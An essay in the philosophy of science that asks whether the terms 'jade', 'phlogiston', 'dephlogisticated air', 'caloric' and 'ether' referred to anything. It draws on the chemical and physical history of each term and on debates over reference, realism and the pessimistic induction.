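Nobody yet knew what jade was made of. In 1846 the French chemist Alexis Damour published an analysis of a piece of white jade carved in India, probably from Chinese stone. He concluded that it was a compact form of tremolite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium. In 1860 British and French troops looted the Summer Palace outside Beijing, and carvings in a bright green stone began to reach Paris. Damour analysed the green stone and found that it was a silicate of sodium and aluminium. In 1863 he proposed the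 name *jadéite* to distinguish it from the white jade.

Damour still called both stones jade, one white and one green. So did jewellers, the public and geologists in East Asia. In 1890 the Japanese geologist Bunjiro Koto translated "jadeite" and "nephrite" with characters meaning "hard jade" and "soft jade", and a Chinese geologist, Zhang Hongzhao, used the same pair in a book of 1921. These scientists knew that the minerals were different but kept the old word for both.

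### Putnam, LaPorte and Hacking on the same history

In a brief discussion of jade in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam said that the term applies to two minerals, although the Chinese do not recognize a difference between them. He said there would also have been two kinds of water if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth. On this account, jade does not undermine his theory, because both minerals were among the samples from the start.

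LaPorte's answer depends on the order of events. The Chinese had used *yu* for thousands of years before the Burmese stone arrived, so jadeite resembles a shipment of XYZ that reaches Earth after people have long been calling H₂O "water". According to Metapsychology, LaPorte says that Putnam's theory would have required the Chinese to withhold the name from the new stone, but that they extended it to the stone after a period of debate and uncertainty.

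The philosopher Ian Hacking examined the jade example in *The contingencies of ambiguity* (2007). According to Hughes's summary in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, Hacking traces the European word to sixteenth-century Mesoamerica, where the Spanish found people using a green stone, supposedly for pains in the side, and called it *piedra de ijada*, "stone of the flank". The French turned *ijada* into *éjade* and then *jade*. The stone's Latin name was *lapis nephriticus*, "kidney stone", which the Swedish mineralogist Axel von Cronstedt shortened to "Nephrit" in 1758, although the Mesoamerican stone was jadeite.

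Putnam and LaPorte both write about how Chinese speakers used "jade", but the Chinese word was *yu*, which covered nephrite first and jadeite later. "Jade" covered jadeite first, and Europeans later extended it to Chinese nephrite. If the first samples alone fixed a word's reference, "jade" would exclude most Chinese jade, and "nephrite" would name jadeite. A causal theorist can avoid this by accepting Devitt's idea that people attach a word to its referent repeatedly. "Jade" then comes to cover both minerals as speakers apply it to both, but this also means that its reference changed.

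Putnam was also wrong about the Chinese. Hughes says they understood that the Burmese stone differed from the stone of Khotan, and Ji Yun clearly told the two apart. They did not know that the stones differed chemically, but confusing them was not why they extended *yu* to the Burmese stone.

LaPorte's account fits this evidence better, although his picture of a debate followed by a decision is too tidy. He cites Ji Yun, whose remark does suggest that people once did not fully accept the Burmese stone as jade. But if Lotus Gemology is right, some Chinese writers were already calling it *yu* three centuries earlier. The records show about ten competing names before 1644 and a slow rise in the stone's standing, but no point at which anyone decided the question. And Ji Yun may have meant only that people did not prize the stone as they prized jade, since his next sentence is about its price.

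### One word for one mineral

Before the Burmese stone arrived, the simplest mapping between *yu* and modern mineralogy seems to have been the one that maps the word to nephrite. Suppose that all the old statements a historian has are about nephrite, and that a mapping's total is 10 units for each rule plus 5 for each exception. The nephrite mapping totals 10, and a mapping to both nephrite and jadeite totals 20. The nephrite mapping is simpler whatever the penalty for an exception, because it has none. Once writers start calling Burmese stones *yu*, each such statement is an exception to the nephrite mapping. Two exceptions produce a tie, and a third makes the two-mineral mapping simpler.

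For the early period, the nephrite mapping wins because including jadeite requires an extra rule, not because anyone had refused to call jadeite *yu*. A total based on accepted statements can't distinguish a stone that speakers excluded from one that they had never seen. If LaPorte is right, early speakers had not settled whether *yu* applied to jadeite, so the simplest mapping makes the word more precise than it was.

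Before Damour, Chinese speakers could not have followed the rule of one word for one mineral, because they had no way to test which mineral a stone was. By 1863 they also had little reason to want such a rule, because the Burmese stone was the more expensive of the two and a dealer who stopped calling it jade would have gained nothing. Mineralogists needed one word for each mineral, so they used "nephrite" and "jadeite" while everyone else kept "jade".

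### Whether jade was ever meant as a mineral

A causal theorist can reply that jade was never supposed to be a mineral, so chemistry could not have shown that the word covered too much. *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's* (Hacking, 2007) shows that Putnam's own theory allows this reply. Putnam said that two liquids are the same if they share important physical properties, and that what counts as important depends on our interests. A stone carver cares about toughness and polish, and may not care whether the stone contains sodium.

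Much of the historical record supports the reply. Liu and colleagues say that *yu* covers agate, turquoise and lapis lazuli as well as nephrite and the Burmese stone. China's four traditional "great jades" include turquoise and a rock from Dushan that is mainly anorthite and zoisite. People were mining the Dushan rock as early as 6000 BCE. These stones are all attractive, take a reasonable polish and are tough enough for intricate carving.

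The simplest mapping for the broad word *yu* covers several kinds of stone rather than one mineral. In six accepted statements, nephrite, the Burmese stone, the Dushan rock, turquoise, agate and lapis lazuli are each called *yu*. Mapping the word to nephrite leaves five exceptions and totals 35 units, while a separate rule for each stone totals 60. A single rule that maps it to "attractive stone, tough enough to carve finely, that takes a polish" leaves no exceptions and totals only 20, even if it counts double because of its length. This rule also agrees with what carvers and buyers looked for.

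If that rule is correct, the Burmese stone was *yu* before anyone in China saw it, and the people who hesitated were mistaken or were only judging its quality. The reply then defends the causal theory by treating the jade case as a discovery rather than a decision.

The expression "real jade" is harder to account for. Ji Yun reserved it for nephrite even when the Burmese stone cost more, so he was not using it for whatever was most valuable. Chinese speakers seem to have had, alongside the broad word, a narrower expression that worked much more like a mineral name, and mapping it to nephrite is simple and faithful. But the expression may instead have meant jade of the traditional sort, from the traditional place, and one remark is not enough to decide between these readings.

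The reply is also weak for European scientists. In his 1846 paper, Damour wrote that mineralogists had always considered "oriental jade" a distinct mineral species. They did mean to name a mineral, and when chemists found two, they could have kept "jade" for the white one and dropped it for the green.

Longy (2018), in *Do we need two notions of natural kind*, agrees that "jade" showed all the features of a natural kind term until the 1860s. She argues that the leading theories of such terms imply that it still is one, although it now covers two chemical kinds. She also argues that calling it an everyday word with open texture does not remove the difficulty. To solve it, she distinguishes scientific kinds from common kinds, so that jade could remain a common kind after it stopped being a candidate for a scientific one. This distinction describes the outcome well, but it leaves open whether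 earlier speakers, who had no reason to separate the two, meant one or the other.

### A third mineral

The same kind of question has come up again about the Burmese stone itself. Liu and colleagues describe a bead, believed to come from a Qing dynasty court necklace, that older tests would have classed as jadeite. Under an electron microscope it proved to be mostly omphacite, a related mineral, with some jadeite mixed in. Other pieces consist mainly of a third mineral, kosmochlor.

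Some gem laboratories responded by naming each piece after its main mineral, as in "omphacite jade". Under one proposal, they would test at least twenty points on every stone, or 2,000 points on a necklace of a hundred beads. Chinese standards use *fei cui* for all three minerals. Lotus Gemology, the Bangkok laboratory where two of the *Broken Bangle* authors work, adopted that name in July 2023 and stopped printing "jadeite" on its reports.

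Liu and colleagues want other laboratories to make the same change. They present it as the correction of a mistake that Damour made in 1863, and *fei cui* as the stone's original name. But they admit that there is no precise point at which a rock stops being *fei cui* as its share of these minerals falls, and that a 50 per cent limit would be arbitrary.

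## Whether phlogiston and dephlogisticated air referred to anything

In the 1780s chemists searched for phlogiston, and most of them eventually concluded that it did not exist. Yet the gas that the English chemist Joseph Priestley called "dephlogisticated air" was oxygen. Both terms come from the same mistaken theory, so comparing them is a good way to find out how wrong a theory can be while its terms still refer to something.

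### Combustion, calcination and reduction

Georg Stahl, a German chemist, coined the word "phlogiston" for the bearer of combustibility. Schurz and Votsis (2014), in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, explain that combustible bodies were supposed to contain phlogiston and give it off when they burned, as a flame or an inflammable gas. A metal heated in air loses its shine and turns into a powder that chemists called a calx, which is now known as an oxide. They called the process calcination and explained it as a loss of phlogiston:

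metal = calx + phlogiston.

If this is right, a calx should turn back into metal when something gives it phlogiston. Charcoal burns well, so chemists took it to be rich in phlogiston, and heating a calx with charcoal does restore the metal, a process called reduction. *The 'Instrumental' Reality of Phlogiston* (Kim 2008) describes a similar experiment that the French chemist Étienne-François Geoffroy reported in 1709. He used a large burning glass to turn iron, copper, tin and lead into a glassy material, then melted it on charcoal and got the metals back. He could also turn gold and silver glassy, but he could not restore them this way. Geoffroy called what the charcoal supplied a "sulphur", and later chemists credited the operation to Stahl.

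The same idea explained why a metal gives off inflammable air, the gas we now call hydrogen, when it dissolves in acid. The metal's calx supposedly joined the acid to form a salt, while the metal's phlogiston escaped.

In 1774 Priestley heated the calx of mercury and collected the gas it gave off. According to the lecture notes *Chemical Revolution*, candles flared in this gas, charcoal glowed brighter and recently suffocated mice revived. Phlogiston theorists thought that a candle goes out in a closed jar because the air can hold no more phlogiston. Since things burned so well in the new gas, Priestley inferred that it could hold more phlogiston than common air and named it dephlogisticated air.

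In 1783 Priestley predicted that inflammable air, which he then took to be phlogiston itself, would turn a calx into metal. He used a burning lens to heat minium, a calx of lead, in a vessel of the gas, and lead appeared. According to Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Priestley wrote that the calx had absorbed something from the gas that was "no other than that to which chemists had unanimously given the name of phlogiston".

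### Lavoisier's replacement and the weight problem

Antoine Lavoisier reversed the explanation of calcination, arguing that metals take something in from the air when they calcine. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2018) explain in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791* that he had heated metals in closed vessels and found that the weight they gained was about equal to that of the air they absorbed. He concluded that the metal is the simple substance and the calx a compound of the metal with oxygen.

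Modern figures show how serious the weight problem is. If 200.6 grams of mercury turn completely into calx, the calx weighs 216.6 grams. If the metal consists of calx and phlogiston, then

weight of phlogiston = 200.6 − 216.6 = −16 grams.

A few chemists suggested that phlogiston has negative weight, but most who kept the theory accepted instead that a calcining metal absorbs something from the air while it gives up phlogiston. In 1784 Henry Cavendish proposed that adding dephlogisticated air to a body is equivalent to removing its phlogiston and adding water. The weights match if phlogiston weighs the same as hydrogen. Taking 2 grams of hydrogen from 200.6 grams of mercury and adding 18 grams of water gives 200.6 − 2 + 18 = 216.6 grams of calx. So weighing the metal and the calx could not refute Cavendish's theory, although he had to assume that mercury contains an ingredient nobody had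 isolated.

Lavoisier used Cavendish's discovery that burning inflammable air produces water to explain Priestley's experiment with minium. The minium had given up its oxygen, which had joined the inflammable air to form water. Priestley had missed the water because he had collected his gas over water. He found it when he repeated the experiment over mercury. In modern figures, 685.6 grams of minium and 8.1 grams of hydrogen yield 621.6 grams of lead and 72.1 grams of water. If the minium had only absorbed the hydrogen, the experiment would have yielded 693.7 grams of lead.

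Lavoisier was also wrong about heat and acids. He thought the heat of a fire comes out of the oxygen gas, which he took to be a compound of oxygen and caloric, a supposed fluid of heat. He chose the name "oxygen", meaning "acid-generator", because he believed every acid contains oxygen, but hydrochloric acid contains none. Chang doubts that Lavoisier's theory explained the known facts better than its rival. Blumenthal and Ladyman compare the theories topic by topic and find that the evidence was overwhelmingly in Lavoisier's favour by 1790–91. They seem right about calcination and the composition of gases. But even if the evidence clearly favoured Lavoisier's theory, that would not show that his opponents' terms referred to nothing, just as his mistake about acids does not show that "oxygen" referred to nothing.

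### Hydrogen and the matter of fire

If "phlogiston" named hydrogen, Priestley was right that phlogiston burns and that minium heated in it becomes lead. Cavendish suggested this identification in 1766, and the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan later defended a version of it. But pure mercury contains no hydrogen, and the hydrogen released when a metal reacts with acid comes from the acid. On this reading, then, the theory's most important claims are false, since it held that metals contain phlogiston and lose it when they calcine.

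Priestley's reaction to the water is also evidence against this mapping. He adopted Cavendish's new view that inflammable air is a compound of phlogiston and water. If "phlogiston" had simply named the gas in his vessel, he could have concluded instead that phlogiston combines with oxygen to form water. He stopped identifying phlogiston with the gas so that he could keep believing that metals contain phlogiston.

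Lewowicz (2009), in *The Purloined Referent*, argues that "phlogiston" always referred to fire matter, and that Lavoisier dropped the word but kept the referent under the name "caloric". Some of the history supports her. Pierre-Joseph Macquer, a leading French chemist, identified phlogiston with the matter of light. Lavoisier moved gradually from the concept of phlogiston to that of caloric, and *Elements and Atoms* finds signs of the transition in his 1777 memoir on combustion. Best, who translated Lavoisier's later attack on phlogiston, comments that the name Lavoisier used there, "igneous fluid", does little more than describe what the fluid was supposed to do.

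Translating "phlogiston" as "caloric" preserves the belief that fire releases a special substance. But it makes the belief that this substance comes out of the burning body false, because Lavoisier's caloric came mainly from the surrounding gas. It also gives "phlogiston" a referent only if caloric exists, and modern chemistry has no such fluid. Lewowicz may have found a good translation from Stahl's theory into Lavoisier's, but both words could still refer to nothing.

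In *The term phlogiston and the notion of "failure to refer"*, Lewowicz (2011) accepts that phlogiston does not exist but says that people can still refer to it, as they can to fictional objects. She takes reference to be a relation between thoughts and objects of any kind. This is a legitimate use of the word, but it implies that astronomers referred to Vulcan as successfully as they did to Neptune. The notion is therefore too broad to help a historian who wants to know which of the two names corresponded to something in the sky.

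### Electrons and energy

Schurz and Votsis explain why the phlogiston theory worked by matching "dephlogistication" to an atom's donation of electrons in forming a chemical bond, and "phlogistication" to the reverse. When mercury calcines, for example, each mercury atom partly gives up two electrons to an oxygen atom. Charcoal restores a metal because it supplies the electrons that the metal had lost to oxygen. But the electrons do not explain the change in weight, since two electrons from every atom in 200.6 grams of mercury weigh only about a thousandth of a gram. They also do not leave the calx, because the oxygen that takes them stays there.

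Other writers identify phlogiston with energy. Chang reports that the historian Douglas Allchin found that many chemists accepted oxygen to explain weights but kept phlogiston to explain what we would call energy. In a chemistry journal, Woodstock identified phlogiston with the chemical potential of a material with respect to its oxide, which is roughly the energy available when the material oxidizes. Habashi (2006), in *Polemic history phlogiston theory electron chem equation gibbs energy*, replied that this was needlessly complicated and that the electron was a simpler analogue.

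Woodstock, in *Polemic History Phlogiston Theory Electron Transfer Voltage*, answered with a formula:

phlogiston = number of electrons × Faraday constant × voltage.

The Faraday constant, about 96,485 coulombs, is the charge on one mole of electrons. When 65.4 grams of zinc (one mole) displace copper from a solution, the zinc gives up two moles of electrons at about 1.10 volts, so the formula gives 2 × 96,485 × 1.10, or about 212 kilojoules. If the zinc displaces silver instead, the voltage is about 1.56 and the result is about 301 kilojoules. Because the energy differs while the number of electrons stays the same, Woodstock concludes that counting electrons is not enough. But his own proposal has a drawback, because if the amount of phlogiston depends on what the zinc reacts with, phlogiston can't be an ingredient of the zinc.

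The table below compares three of these mappings on six claims that at least some phlogiston theorists accepted. It omits caloric because it is not part of modern chemistry.

| Old statement | Hydrogen | Electrons | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A metal gives up phlogiston when it calcines | False | True | True |
| A calx takes up phlogiston when charcoal restores the metal | False | True | True |
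| Metals and charcoal give up the same thing | False | True | True |
| Phlogiston is a kind of matter | True | True | False |
| The inflammable air from a metal in acid is phlogiston | True | False | False |
| A calx is what remains of a metal without its phlogiston | False | False | False |

If each rule counts for 10 units and each exception for 5, the electron mapping totals 20, the energy mapping 25 and the hydrogen mapping 30. Mapping "phlogiston" to nothing makes all six statements false and also totals 30. With rules still at 10 units, the electron mapping is the simplest of the four whenever an exception counts for more than 2.5.

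### A short translation that names no substance

The table makes the electron mapping look somewhat better than it is. Calxes are also full of electrons, so containing electrons can't be what distinguishes a metal from its calx. The metal differs in giving up some of its electrons more readily. Schurz and Votsis, who say plainly that phlogiston does not exist, therefore translate whole expressions rather than the word "phlogiston" by itself. They translate "releases phlogiston" as "is oxidized" and "takes up phlogiston" as "is reduced", where oxidation means giving up electrons, whether or not oxygen is involved.

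These two rules are very short, and they make what phlogiston theorists said about calcining metals, dissolving them in acid and recovering them from their calxes come out true. They even make one old name more accurate than its replacement. In 1774 the Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele treated hydrochloric acid, then called muriatic acid, with a manganese mineral and obtained chlorine, which he called "dephlogisticated muriatic acid". Lavoisier's followers called it "oxygenated muriatic acid" because they thought it contained oxygen, which it does not. If "dephlogisticated" means "oxidized", Scheele's name describes the reaction correctly, because the chlorine in the acid has given up electrons.

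The rules give the wrong translation for "dephlogisticated air", Priestley's name for oxygen. It would become "oxidized air", but oxygen is not air that has lost electrons. A historian would have to list the name as an exception, even though it is the phlogiston term that most plainly corresponds to something real.

The translation also leaves out the substance. A verb phrase can describe a real process even if a noun in it names nothing, as when someone says that a patient has been released from a demon's grip and the patient has in fact recovered. But phlogiston theorists thought they were describing a substance as well as a process. Kim argues that for early eighteenth-century French chemists phlogiston was as real as any other chemical substance. They listed it in their affinity tables, which showed how readily substances combine, beside the acids and metals they kept in bottles. Even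 Stahl thought that a material ingredient was moving, although the electron reading suits him better than it suits most later chemists. He held that nobody could collect the phlogiston a metal released and that its presence could only be inferred from its transfer between bodies.

Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, draws a different conclusion from the same successes. He argues that the phlogiston theory correctly described part of the world's causal structure and that some of its central terms can count as referring, but he thinks a realist does not need to settle which ones. On his view, ontic structural realism, what survives a change of theory is a structure of relations, such as the fact that calcination and reduction undo each other. Schurz's *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (2011) supports a similar idea with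 a theorem. If an old theory and a later one both succeed in some domain, then under certain conditions the expressions responsible for the old theory's success correspond to expressions in the later one.

This is a reasonable defence of scientific progress, and it may be all a realist needs. But it does not supply a referent for "phlogiston", because the phrase "releases phlogiston" may correspond to something only as a whole. For most uses of the noun, the better conclusion is that it named nothing, although this is not the simplest translation.

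### Kitcher and McLeish on dephlogisticated air

Priestley made the gas he called "dephlogisticated air", breathed it and described what it did to a candle flame. But if "phlogiston" named nothing, "dephlogisticated air" seems to have named nothing too, since no air can have had its phlogiston removed. In 1978 Kitcher used this name as his main example of a word whose tokens, or individual uses, differ in reference. When Priestley reported that dephlogisticated air had made his chest feel light, he was talking about the gas he had breathed, so that token named oxygen. When he used the name for whatever remains after air loses its phlogiston, the token named nothing. The name's reference potential included both of these ways of fixing what a token refers to, and Priestley did not know that only one of them picked out a gas.

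The philosopher Christina McLeish objects that nothing sorts the tokens into these two groups. She considers three ways in which Kitcher might do it, and rejects each of them:

- He might rely on what we now believe about oxygen. But Priestley did not have those beliefs, and an interpreter should explain his words by thoughts he could reasonably have had.
- He might rely on Priestley's physical contact with the gas. But contact alone runs into the qua problem.
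- He might rely on what Priestley would have said if he had learned the truth. McLeish doubts that there is always a fact about this. Even if there is, she sees no reason why it should determine what he referred to in real life.

The second argument is weaker than it looks, because Priestley did more than point at a gas. He also compared it with common air, using a test described in *Air and Water*. He mixed a sample of air with "nitrous air" (nitric oxide) over water and measured how much the volume shrank. The more it shrank, the fitter the air was for breathing. Common air gave a different result from the new gas, and it served as a foil in Stanford and Kitcher's sense. That is enough to exclude "gas" or "breathable air" as the kind he named.

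McLeish's objection is harder to answer when one sentence involves both methods of fixing reference. Suppose Priestley wrote that dephlogisticated air, being free of phlogiston, made a candle burn brightly. The term seems to refer to oxygen if we go by the flame, but to nothing if we go by the explanation, and we can't tell from the sentence which of them fixed the reference. Kitcher could look for the intention that mattered most to Priestley at the time, but he may not find one in the text.

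On a simpler account of the evidence, almost all of Priestley's tokens of "dephlogisticated air" named oxygen. Blumenthal and Ladyman show that he kept changing his mind about what the gas was made of. In 1786 he called it a compound of nitric acid and heat in one place and a simple substance in another. By 1790 he thought it was about nine-tenths water. If a description of its composition had fixed the reference, each change of mind could have given the name a new referent or none. But Priestley plainly thought he was revising his account of one gas.

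Other chemists treated the gas in the same way. Scheele made it independently, called it "fire air" and believed that it contained phlogiston, contrary to what Priestley's name implied. Scheele and Priestley could disagree about its composition only because they were talking about the same gas. Klein (2014) argues more generally that the two chemical systems were not incommensurable, since they shared methods and important classes of substances. The false etymology of "dephlogisticated air" matters little, as with "oxygen" and "nephrite".

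Phlogiston theory could be completely wrong about the composition of the gas while the name "dephlogisticated air" still referred to it, because chemists could make the gas and recognize it without the theory. A few tokens may still have referred to nothing, such as those Priestley meant purely as a description of what any air would become without its phlogiston. Kitcher is right to allow for them, but a historian should assume that a token referred to the gas unless the context suggests otherwise.

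### The vocabulary of the Chemical Revolution as data

Aguilar-Valdez and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2026), in *Modeling Changing Scientific Concepts with Complex Networks*, studied how vocabulary changed in the Royal Society Corpus, which contains 47,837 English publications from 1665 to 1996. They selected 2,337 documents from the six decades between the 1750s and the 1800s that contained terms relevant to the discovery of oxygen. They used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words by how they occur together in documents, and chose six topics. They treated a topic's top ten words as the core of a concept and its top fifty as the periphery.

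In the 1780s one of the topics was labelled "air" and had "acid" among its central words. By the 1800s its label was "acid", "oxygen" had appeared among its peripheral words, and "calx" and "phlogiston" had dropped out. This fits histories in which Lavoisier's theory of acids played a large part in the change.

The researchers also built a network for each decade by linking documents with similar mixtures of topics. The first and last networks each had between 400 and 500 documents, but the number of links grew from 30,037 to 62,639. The number of clusters of closely linked documents fell from five to three, and the clusters became less distinct. Aguilar-Valdez and Degaetano-Ortlieb interpret this as a mixing of ideas that may have made communication harder.

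The results depend on how the researchers sampled the texts. The change from "air" to "acid" appeared when each decade's model used only that decade's documents. When they added all earlier documents to each model, labels such as "air" and "plant" persisted. Their corpus contains no French texts, so Lavoisier's own articles are missing, and they warn that their method represents rare words poorly.

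A better corpus would still not show what "phlogiston" referred to. The word would disappear from chemical writing if chemists had decided that it named nothing, but also if, as Lewowicz believes, Lavoisier had renamed its referent. The study also can't show whether "oxygen" and "dephlogisticated air" named the same gas, because its method assumes an underlying concept and tracks the words that express it. The model also seems to count single words, so it would treat the "air" in "dephlogisticated air" and in "fixed air", the old name for carbon dioxide, as the same item. But historians can use such data to find out when usage changed and choose which documents to read. A text from the years when both vocabularies were current is more likely to contain a chemist explaining to a colleague what a word applied to.

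### The corrections chemists accepted

The deciding evidence for "dephlogisticated air" would be how chemists responded when the recipe and the description conflicted. If someone had made the gas from mercury calx, become convinced that it contained phlogiston and therefore refused to call it dephlogisticated air, the description would have mattered more than the sample. Several such cases would support Kitcher's division of the tokens, or even the view that the name was usually empty. Priestley's many revisions suggest instead that the sample mattered more.

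For "phlogiston", the most useful evidence comes from chemists who changed their minds. Kirwan is a good example because he had identified phlogiston with solid inflammable air. He thought the phlogiston in a heated metal could combine with dephlogisticated air to form fixed air, but experiments showed that calxes yield no fixed air unless they are contaminated with carbon. In 1791 he renounced phlogiston. He surely still believed in inflammable air, which anyone could make by dropping iron into acid, but he gave up the belief that metals contain phlogiston and lose it when they calcine. If the word had just named hydrogen for him, he would have said he had been wrong about where phlogiston is found.

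It remains uncertain whether "phlogiston" referred to anything when used by chemists who accepted oxygen but kept phlogiston. *The 'absolute existence' of phlogiston* argues that its late defenders had moved from defending a particular hypothesis about combustion to defending a distinctly chemical conception of matter, which they thought Lavoisier's reliance on weight would destroy. If their textbooks still listed phlogiston among the substances and speculated about its weight, these chemists meant a kind of matter, and the word named nothing. But some of them may have accepted that phlogiston was a state or power of bodies, as long as it explained heat and light. For those writers, Woodstock's translation into energy could be correct.

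## Whether the success of caloric and ether theories shows that their terms referred

Physicists had more success with caloric and the ether than chemists had with phlogiston. Caloric was Lavoisier's supposed fluid of heat, and the ether was a medium supposed to fill all space and carry light. Physicists used both to make correct predictions for decades before giving them up. Many philosophers take a theory's success as evidence that its terms refer. If they are right, "caloric" and "ether" probably referred to something.

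### Laudan's argument

Scientific realists hold that our best theories are at least roughly true. Their best-known argument comes from Putnam, who wrote that on any other view the success of science would be a miracle. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) compared this argument with the historical record. He counted a theory as successful if it had led to confirmed predictions and explained a wide range of facts. He thought that by a much stricter standard, science might have had little success for realists to explain.

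Laudan found that some theories failed even though their terms referred. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents did badly for about thirty years, until geologists accepted a heavily modified version in the 1960s. Most eighteenth-century chemists abandoned the atomic theory because they could do so little with it.

Laudan also found successful theories whose central terms, by present standards, referred to nothing. Physicists used caloric to explain how heat spreads and what it does in chemical reactions, and they used the ether to explain reflection, refraction and polarization. His list has a dozen such theories, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy and the vital forces of physiology.

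His most striking example is a prediction from the wave theory of the French physicist Augustin Fresnel, who took light to be a vibration of the ether. When a small round disc blocks a narrow beam of light, some light bends around the rim and reaches the centre of the shadow. The centre is equally far from every point on the rim, so the waves arrive in step and reinforce each other. There should therefore be a bright spot at the centre, where almost anyone would expect darkness. Experimenters looked for the spot and found it. Yet Putnam had used "ether" as an example of a term that fails to refer.

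A realist could say that a theory's success shows only that some of its terms refer. Laudan replies that this gives up too much, because realists also want each new theory to keep the referents of its successful predecessor, and they can't demand that without knowing which of the old terms referred.

Psillos, in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, calls Laudan's argument simple but powerful. However, Laudan took the claim that "ether" named nothing from Putnam and did not show it independently. Realists can therefore answer either that the terms did refer or that the theories' successes never depended on those terms.

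### The ether as the electromagnetic field

Hardin and Rosenberg gave the first answer in their paper *In defense of convergent realism* (1982). They suggested that a term may refer to whatever plays the causal role its users had in mind. In classical physics after Einstein, light consists of waves in the electromagnetic field, the pattern of electric and magnetic forces throughout a region. The field does much of what the ether was supposed to do, so they concluded that "ether" had referred to the field all along.

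Laudan (1984), in *Realism without the Real*, objected that Hardin and Rosenberg's rule makes reference too easy. Aristotle explained the fall of heavy bodies by their natural place, Descartes by vortices of matter, and Newton by gravitational attraction. The rule implies that Aristotle and Descartes were both talking about Newton's attraction, though the idea of a force acting at a distance was foreign to them. Laudan seems right to say that the rule wrongly treats having the same problem to solve as believing in the same things.

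Psillos's version is stricter because the referent must satisfy the core causal description, which lists the properties anything would need to play the role. He thinks that the field satisfies the core description of the ether, since both carry light waves, and that the ether's mechanical nature was not part of the core. Rivat accepts that the two share some properties, such as being continuous and storing the energy of light. But he argues that a description this general could also fit something quite different, like a background spacetime containing photons (particles of light).

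### Caloric and the parts of a theory that did the work

Psillos gave the second answer about caloric. He argued that the founders of thermodynamics, the later theory of heat and work, selected and kept what was true in the caloric theory. If the caloric theory's successes came from that part, a realist can accept that caloric, the supposed fluid, did not exist.

Some of the history supports him. In 1783 Lavoisier and Laplace measured the heat that bodies gave off by how much ice it melted. They mentioned two hypotheses, that heat is a fluid and that it is a motion of particles, but did not choose between them because their measurements did not depend on which was true.

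In *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2003), Chang objects that beliefs about caloric as a material substance, which later theories rejected, were central to the caloric theory's successes. For example, as Schurz and Votsis describe it, caloric theorists explained thermal expansion by holding that particles of caloric repel each other, so a body that takes in more caloric pushes harder against its own boundaries and grows. Without the repulsion, the theory no longer explains why heated bodies expand.

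Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound is harder to classify. Newton's formula gives about 280 metres per second for air at freezing point, but the real speed is about 331. Laplace saw that a sound wave squeezes the air too quickly for the heat to escape. The squeezed air warms up and becomes springier, which raises the calculated speed by a factor of about 1.18, to about 330. The calculation depends only on the fact that quick compression warms air, so Psillos's answer applies to it. But Laplace explained the warming by saying that compression releases hidden caloric, and Chang's objection applies to that explanation.

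Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that basic standards of historical adequacy are robust enough to help settle this dispute. That is more hopeful than the common view that each side can find history to support its position. But the two sides also need to agree on whether explaining something counts as a success, and historical accuracy alone won't produce that agreement.

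### Stanford's objection to both answers

Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, argues that these answers would not save realism even if they succeeded. If "ether" referred to the field, then physicists referred to it while being wrong about nearly everything except that it helped cause what they observed. Today's physicists may be in the same position with their own terms, so the history gives us no reason to trust what they say about the things they refer to.

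Separating the useful parts of a theory from the rest doesn't help either, unless scientists can do it before the theory is abandoned. Stanford shows that good scientists have got this wrong. Lavoisier found it hard to conceive of the phenomena of heat without a real, very subtle fluid. In the 1890s the German biologist August Weismann argued that cells could not become different unless each kind received different hereditary material. Later scientists discarded what each man had thought indispensable, and only hindsight shows which parts of their theories they could have done without.

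Stanford's objection counts strongly against using past successes to support belief in current theories, but it does not show that the old terms failed to refer. Weismann was wrong about how hereditary material is shared out, but "chromatin" still named something he and his colleagues could see in cell nuclei.

### Worrall and the survival of equations

The philosopher John Worrall tried in 1989 to defend realism without relying on reference. According to his structural realism, as Schurz and Votsis summarize it, scientific revolutions discard the unobservable things an old theory described but keep the structure that helped produce its success.

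His main example is Fresnel's laws for the reflection of light. Suppose light hits glass at an angle i, measured from the perpendicular, and continues inside the glass at an angle r. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane in which the rays lie, one of the laws says (leaving out a minus sign)

reflected amplitude / incoming amplitude = sin(i − r) / sin(i + r).

If light strikes ordinary glass at an angle of incidence i of 30 degrees, the angle of refraction r is about 19.5 degrees. The ratio of the reflected wave's amplitude to the incoming wave's is then sin 10.5° / sin 49.5°, or about 0.24. Since a wave's energy is proportional to the square of its amplitude, about 6 per cent of the light's energy is reflected. Fresnel thought the amplitude was how far the particles of the ether moved from side to side. Physicists still use his formula, but in Maxwell's theory the amplitude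 is the strength of the wave's electric field.

Schurz and Votsis find the same pattern in theories of heat. Joseph Black, a Scottish chemist, observed that melting ice takes up heat without getting warmer, and he inferred that some of the caloric becomes latent, or hidden. Modern physicists say that the energy breaks the bonds between molecules and is stored as potential energy. Like caloric theorists, they explain thermal expansion by an increase in internal pressure, but they attribute the pressure to the motion of molecules. Schurz and Votsis admit that the two theories share only a modest amount of structure in Black's case, since he gave no details of how caloric became latent.

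Stanford doubts that anyone can separate a theory's structure from its other claims. If the structure is just the equations, he thinks their survival is not enough to show that the theory described anything important about the world. For example, the English scientist Francis Galton proposed that a child's hereditary material comes from its ancestors in fixed proportions. On each side of the family, 1/4 comes from the parent, 1/8 from the grandparents together, 1/16 from the great-grandparents, and so on. Galton's fractions still give correct averages for some populations, but geneticists do not think they describe anything important about how inheritance works.

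Fresnel's law is a better example than Galton's, because it follows directly from Maxwell's theory and covers the same reflections for the same kind of reason. It supports the view that Fresnel discovered something real about light. But the law's survival doesn't show what "ether" referred to, because physicists could have kept the equation whether the word named the field or nothing.

### Caloric as heat and caloric as entropy

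A historian who follows the caloric theory's equations ends up with two referents for "caloric". Caloric theorists believed that caloric is never created or destroyed. No quantity in modern physics behaves like that in every case they studied, but heat does in some and entropy does in others.

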